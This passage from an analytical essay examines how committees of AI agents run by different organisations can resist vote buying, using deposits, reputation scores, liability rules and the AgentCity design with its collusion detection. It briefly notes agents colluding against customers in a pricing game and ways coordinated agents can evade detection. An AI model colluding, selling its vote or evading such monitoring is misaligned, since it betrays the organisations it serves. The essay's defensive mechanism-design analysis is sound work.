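Dal Bó finds that secret voting works best when members care mainly about the decision itself. Open voting works better when they suffer mainly for casting the wrong vote, as legislators who have to face constituents do. This may explain why, when Dal Bó wrote in 2004, the European Central Bank voted in secret and the Bank of England in public.

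A deposit that a member forfeits for a corrupt vote creates this kind of personal cost. If each organisation deposits $50,000 and has a 20% chance of being caught, selling its vote costs it $10,000 on average, whether or not the vote was decisive. To buy all three votes, the processor would have to pay about $30,000 instead of $3.

The contract has to distinguish corruption from error. A reviewer with the payments committee's caseload sees 30 bad requests a month and approves six of them by mistake. If a fifth of those mistakes came to light and the reviewer forfeited $50,000 for each, it would lose an average of $60,000 a month without ever taking a bribe, and no sensible organisation would join. Taking deposits only for proven corruption fixes this, but corruption is harder to prove than error, so the chance of being caught falls and the deposit has to rise.

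**Reputation.** A record of past conduct works like a deposit if a good name brings in future business. The usual weakness is that an agent can build up trust on small cases and cash it in on a large one. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a typical scoring formula:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × latest score.

Pay ranges from 75% of the base rate for the worst reputation to 125% for the best. If λ is 0.9, an agent with a reputation of 0.95 that scores zero on one task drops to 0.855, and its pay for the next task falls by about 4%. That would not deter an agent from selling its vote on a $50,000 payment, so the committee should require a deposit on large cases even from agents with good scores. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes two further problems with scores that agents give one another: language models tend to give praise too much weight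 when they combine reports, and an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

**Random selection.** Choosing voters at random adds little protection against Dal Bó's scheme unless the members also have something to lose by voting corruptly. Suppose software draws three voters from a pool of 30 organisations for each case. An outsider who has to pay in advance and can afford three bribes has only a 2% chance of controlling two of the three votes. But the processor doesn't have to pay in advance, so it can make the same conditional offer to all 30 and pay $1 to each of the three that the software selects.

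**Liability.** The effect of liability depends on who shares the loss. If all three organisations split it equally however they voted, a member can't reduce its share by refusing, and the $3 offer still works. If only those that approved pay, a member benefits from refusing even when it expects to be outvoted. In the processor example, each of the three would owe $10,000 after a 3–0 vote and could avoid that by switching to no, so the processor would have to offer each of them more than $10,000.

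This rule can make members too cautious. A bank that earns $2 from each payment and bears $10,000 of the loss from a bad one should refuse any payment that is more than 0.02% likely to be bad, a hundredth of the company's own 2% threshold. The contract can correct this by also charging the member the same share of the cost of a wrong refusal. A member that pays half of the $20,000 cost of a bad payment and half of the $400 cost of a wrong refusal has the same threshold as the company.

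**Agreements among the members.** Members can also protect themselves with a binding agreement to reject the processor's offer. Dal Bó finds that such an agreement ends free capture, and that letting a committee change its voting rule after hearing an offer also helps. For example, the three organisations could switch to unanimity for that decision. They should be able to make the rule stricter but not looser.

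An outsider can adapt, however. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes an optimal scheme in which the outsider openly bribes more members than it needs, with bribes that are small relative to the stakes. Members that can make binding agreements against the processor can also make them against a customer or competitor, as the agents did in the pricing game.

### AgentCity and separated powers

Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity*, from April 2026, combines several of these remedies in a design for agents with many owners. Agents propose and vote on the rules for each task. Those rules become *smart contracts*, programs on a public blockchain that run as written. Other software carries out the work under the contracts. People settle disputes. Every agent has a person or organisation that answers for it and can lose a deposit. Agents can't change the basic rules or the way the system scores them.

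This separation means that winning a vote doesn't give an agent access to the money, much as the payments reviewers have no bank password. It doesn't by itself stop someone from buying the vote. A public blockchain could make that easier if it shows how each agent voted, because an outsider can then see which votes were decisive and a smart contract can guarantee that the bribe is paid.

Ruan and Zhang calculate the minimum cost of bribing the human panel that settles disputes. It is two thirds of the number of adjudicators, rounded up to a whole number, times one adjudicator's deposit. If the deposits together equal the value of the project, bribing a panel of seven would cost at least 5/7 of that value, or about 71%.

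This holds only if a bribed adjudicator is certain to lose the deposit. If the chance of losing it is 10%, the price falls to about 7% of the project's value. Taking an adjudicator's deposit also requires five of the panel's seven votes, a two-thirds majority, so three bribed adjudicators could protect one another. The figure therefore depends on a check from outside the panel, such as the watchdog that Ruan and Zhang also propose.

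The design also looks for groups of agents that vote together. Agents rank all the options, and the software flags pairs whose rankings are too similar. If five agents ranked 20 options identically, the similarity would be more than six standard deviations from what chance would produce. With five options, it would be about 2.4. The payments committee has only two options, pay or refuse, so the same formula gives one standard deviation, which is not evidence of coordination. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small groups, and groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection.

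The paper sets out 23 hypotheses for its main experiment, with 200 agents, but reports no results for them. It also assumes that the agents that register members and turn decisions into code are trustworthy. On the joint committee, whoever did those jobs could add a voter or alter a decision.

One of AgentCity's simpler rules, which bars adjudicators with ties to a participating agent, would be useful right away. The company and supplier could apply it by letting their own agents present evidence on disputed invoices and giving all three votes to outside reviewers. Both sides would pay equally for the reviewers, whose fees would not depend on how they voted. This would remove the two predictable votes, although an outsider could still try to buy the reviewers' votes.

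### Open questions

**Who pays for careful review?** Suppose a thorough check of a payment costs $60 and would prevent an expected loss of $124. The check is worth doing, but if three organisations share the loss equally, each saves only about $41, so none of them will pay for it alone. They could pay $20 each, but then they would need a way to tell a careful review from a careless one, and both may end in the same one-word verdict. AgentCity would also run short of money under its default settings, with its treasury taking in $51,000 a month and paying out $98,700 until people adjusted the fees and rewards.

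If a committee of three agents, each run by a different organisation, needs only two votes to approve an invoice and all three approve a forged one, no single refusal would have changed the outcome. A rule that holds only decisive voters liable would therefore leave nobody liable. Splitting the loss equally avoids this, but a careful organisation then pays as much as a careless one. If all three agents run on the same model and miss the same forgery, it is also unclear what the model's supplier should pay. A contract can divide the loss among the organisations that sign it, but the supplier may not be one of them.

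A party that secretly supplies several members can control a committee's vote. If it controls 10 of the 30 organisations in the pool, it has a 25% chance of holding at least two of three randomly drawn seats. Tying every agent to a verified person or company would catch the simplest cases, but not a party that works through subsidiaries or a shared contractor. Deposits make extra seats more expensive, but a party that stays undetected gets its deposits back. In AgentCity, each agent has one vote whatever its deposit or reputation, so the protection depends on a register of who controls each agent, which someone has to verify across company and national borders.

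An organisation needs to see its agent's votes to check whether the agent serves it well and to correct it when it doesn't. But if it can see the votes, it can also sell them, since it writes the agent's instructions. Hiding votes from outsiders does little good when the organisation itself is the seller. To hide them from the organisations as well, all three agents would have to run on a neutral system whose records none of the organisations could read, and the organisations would have to trust whoever operates it. Releasing the votes after six months would restore some accountability, but an outsider could still buy a vote by promising to pay once it is released.
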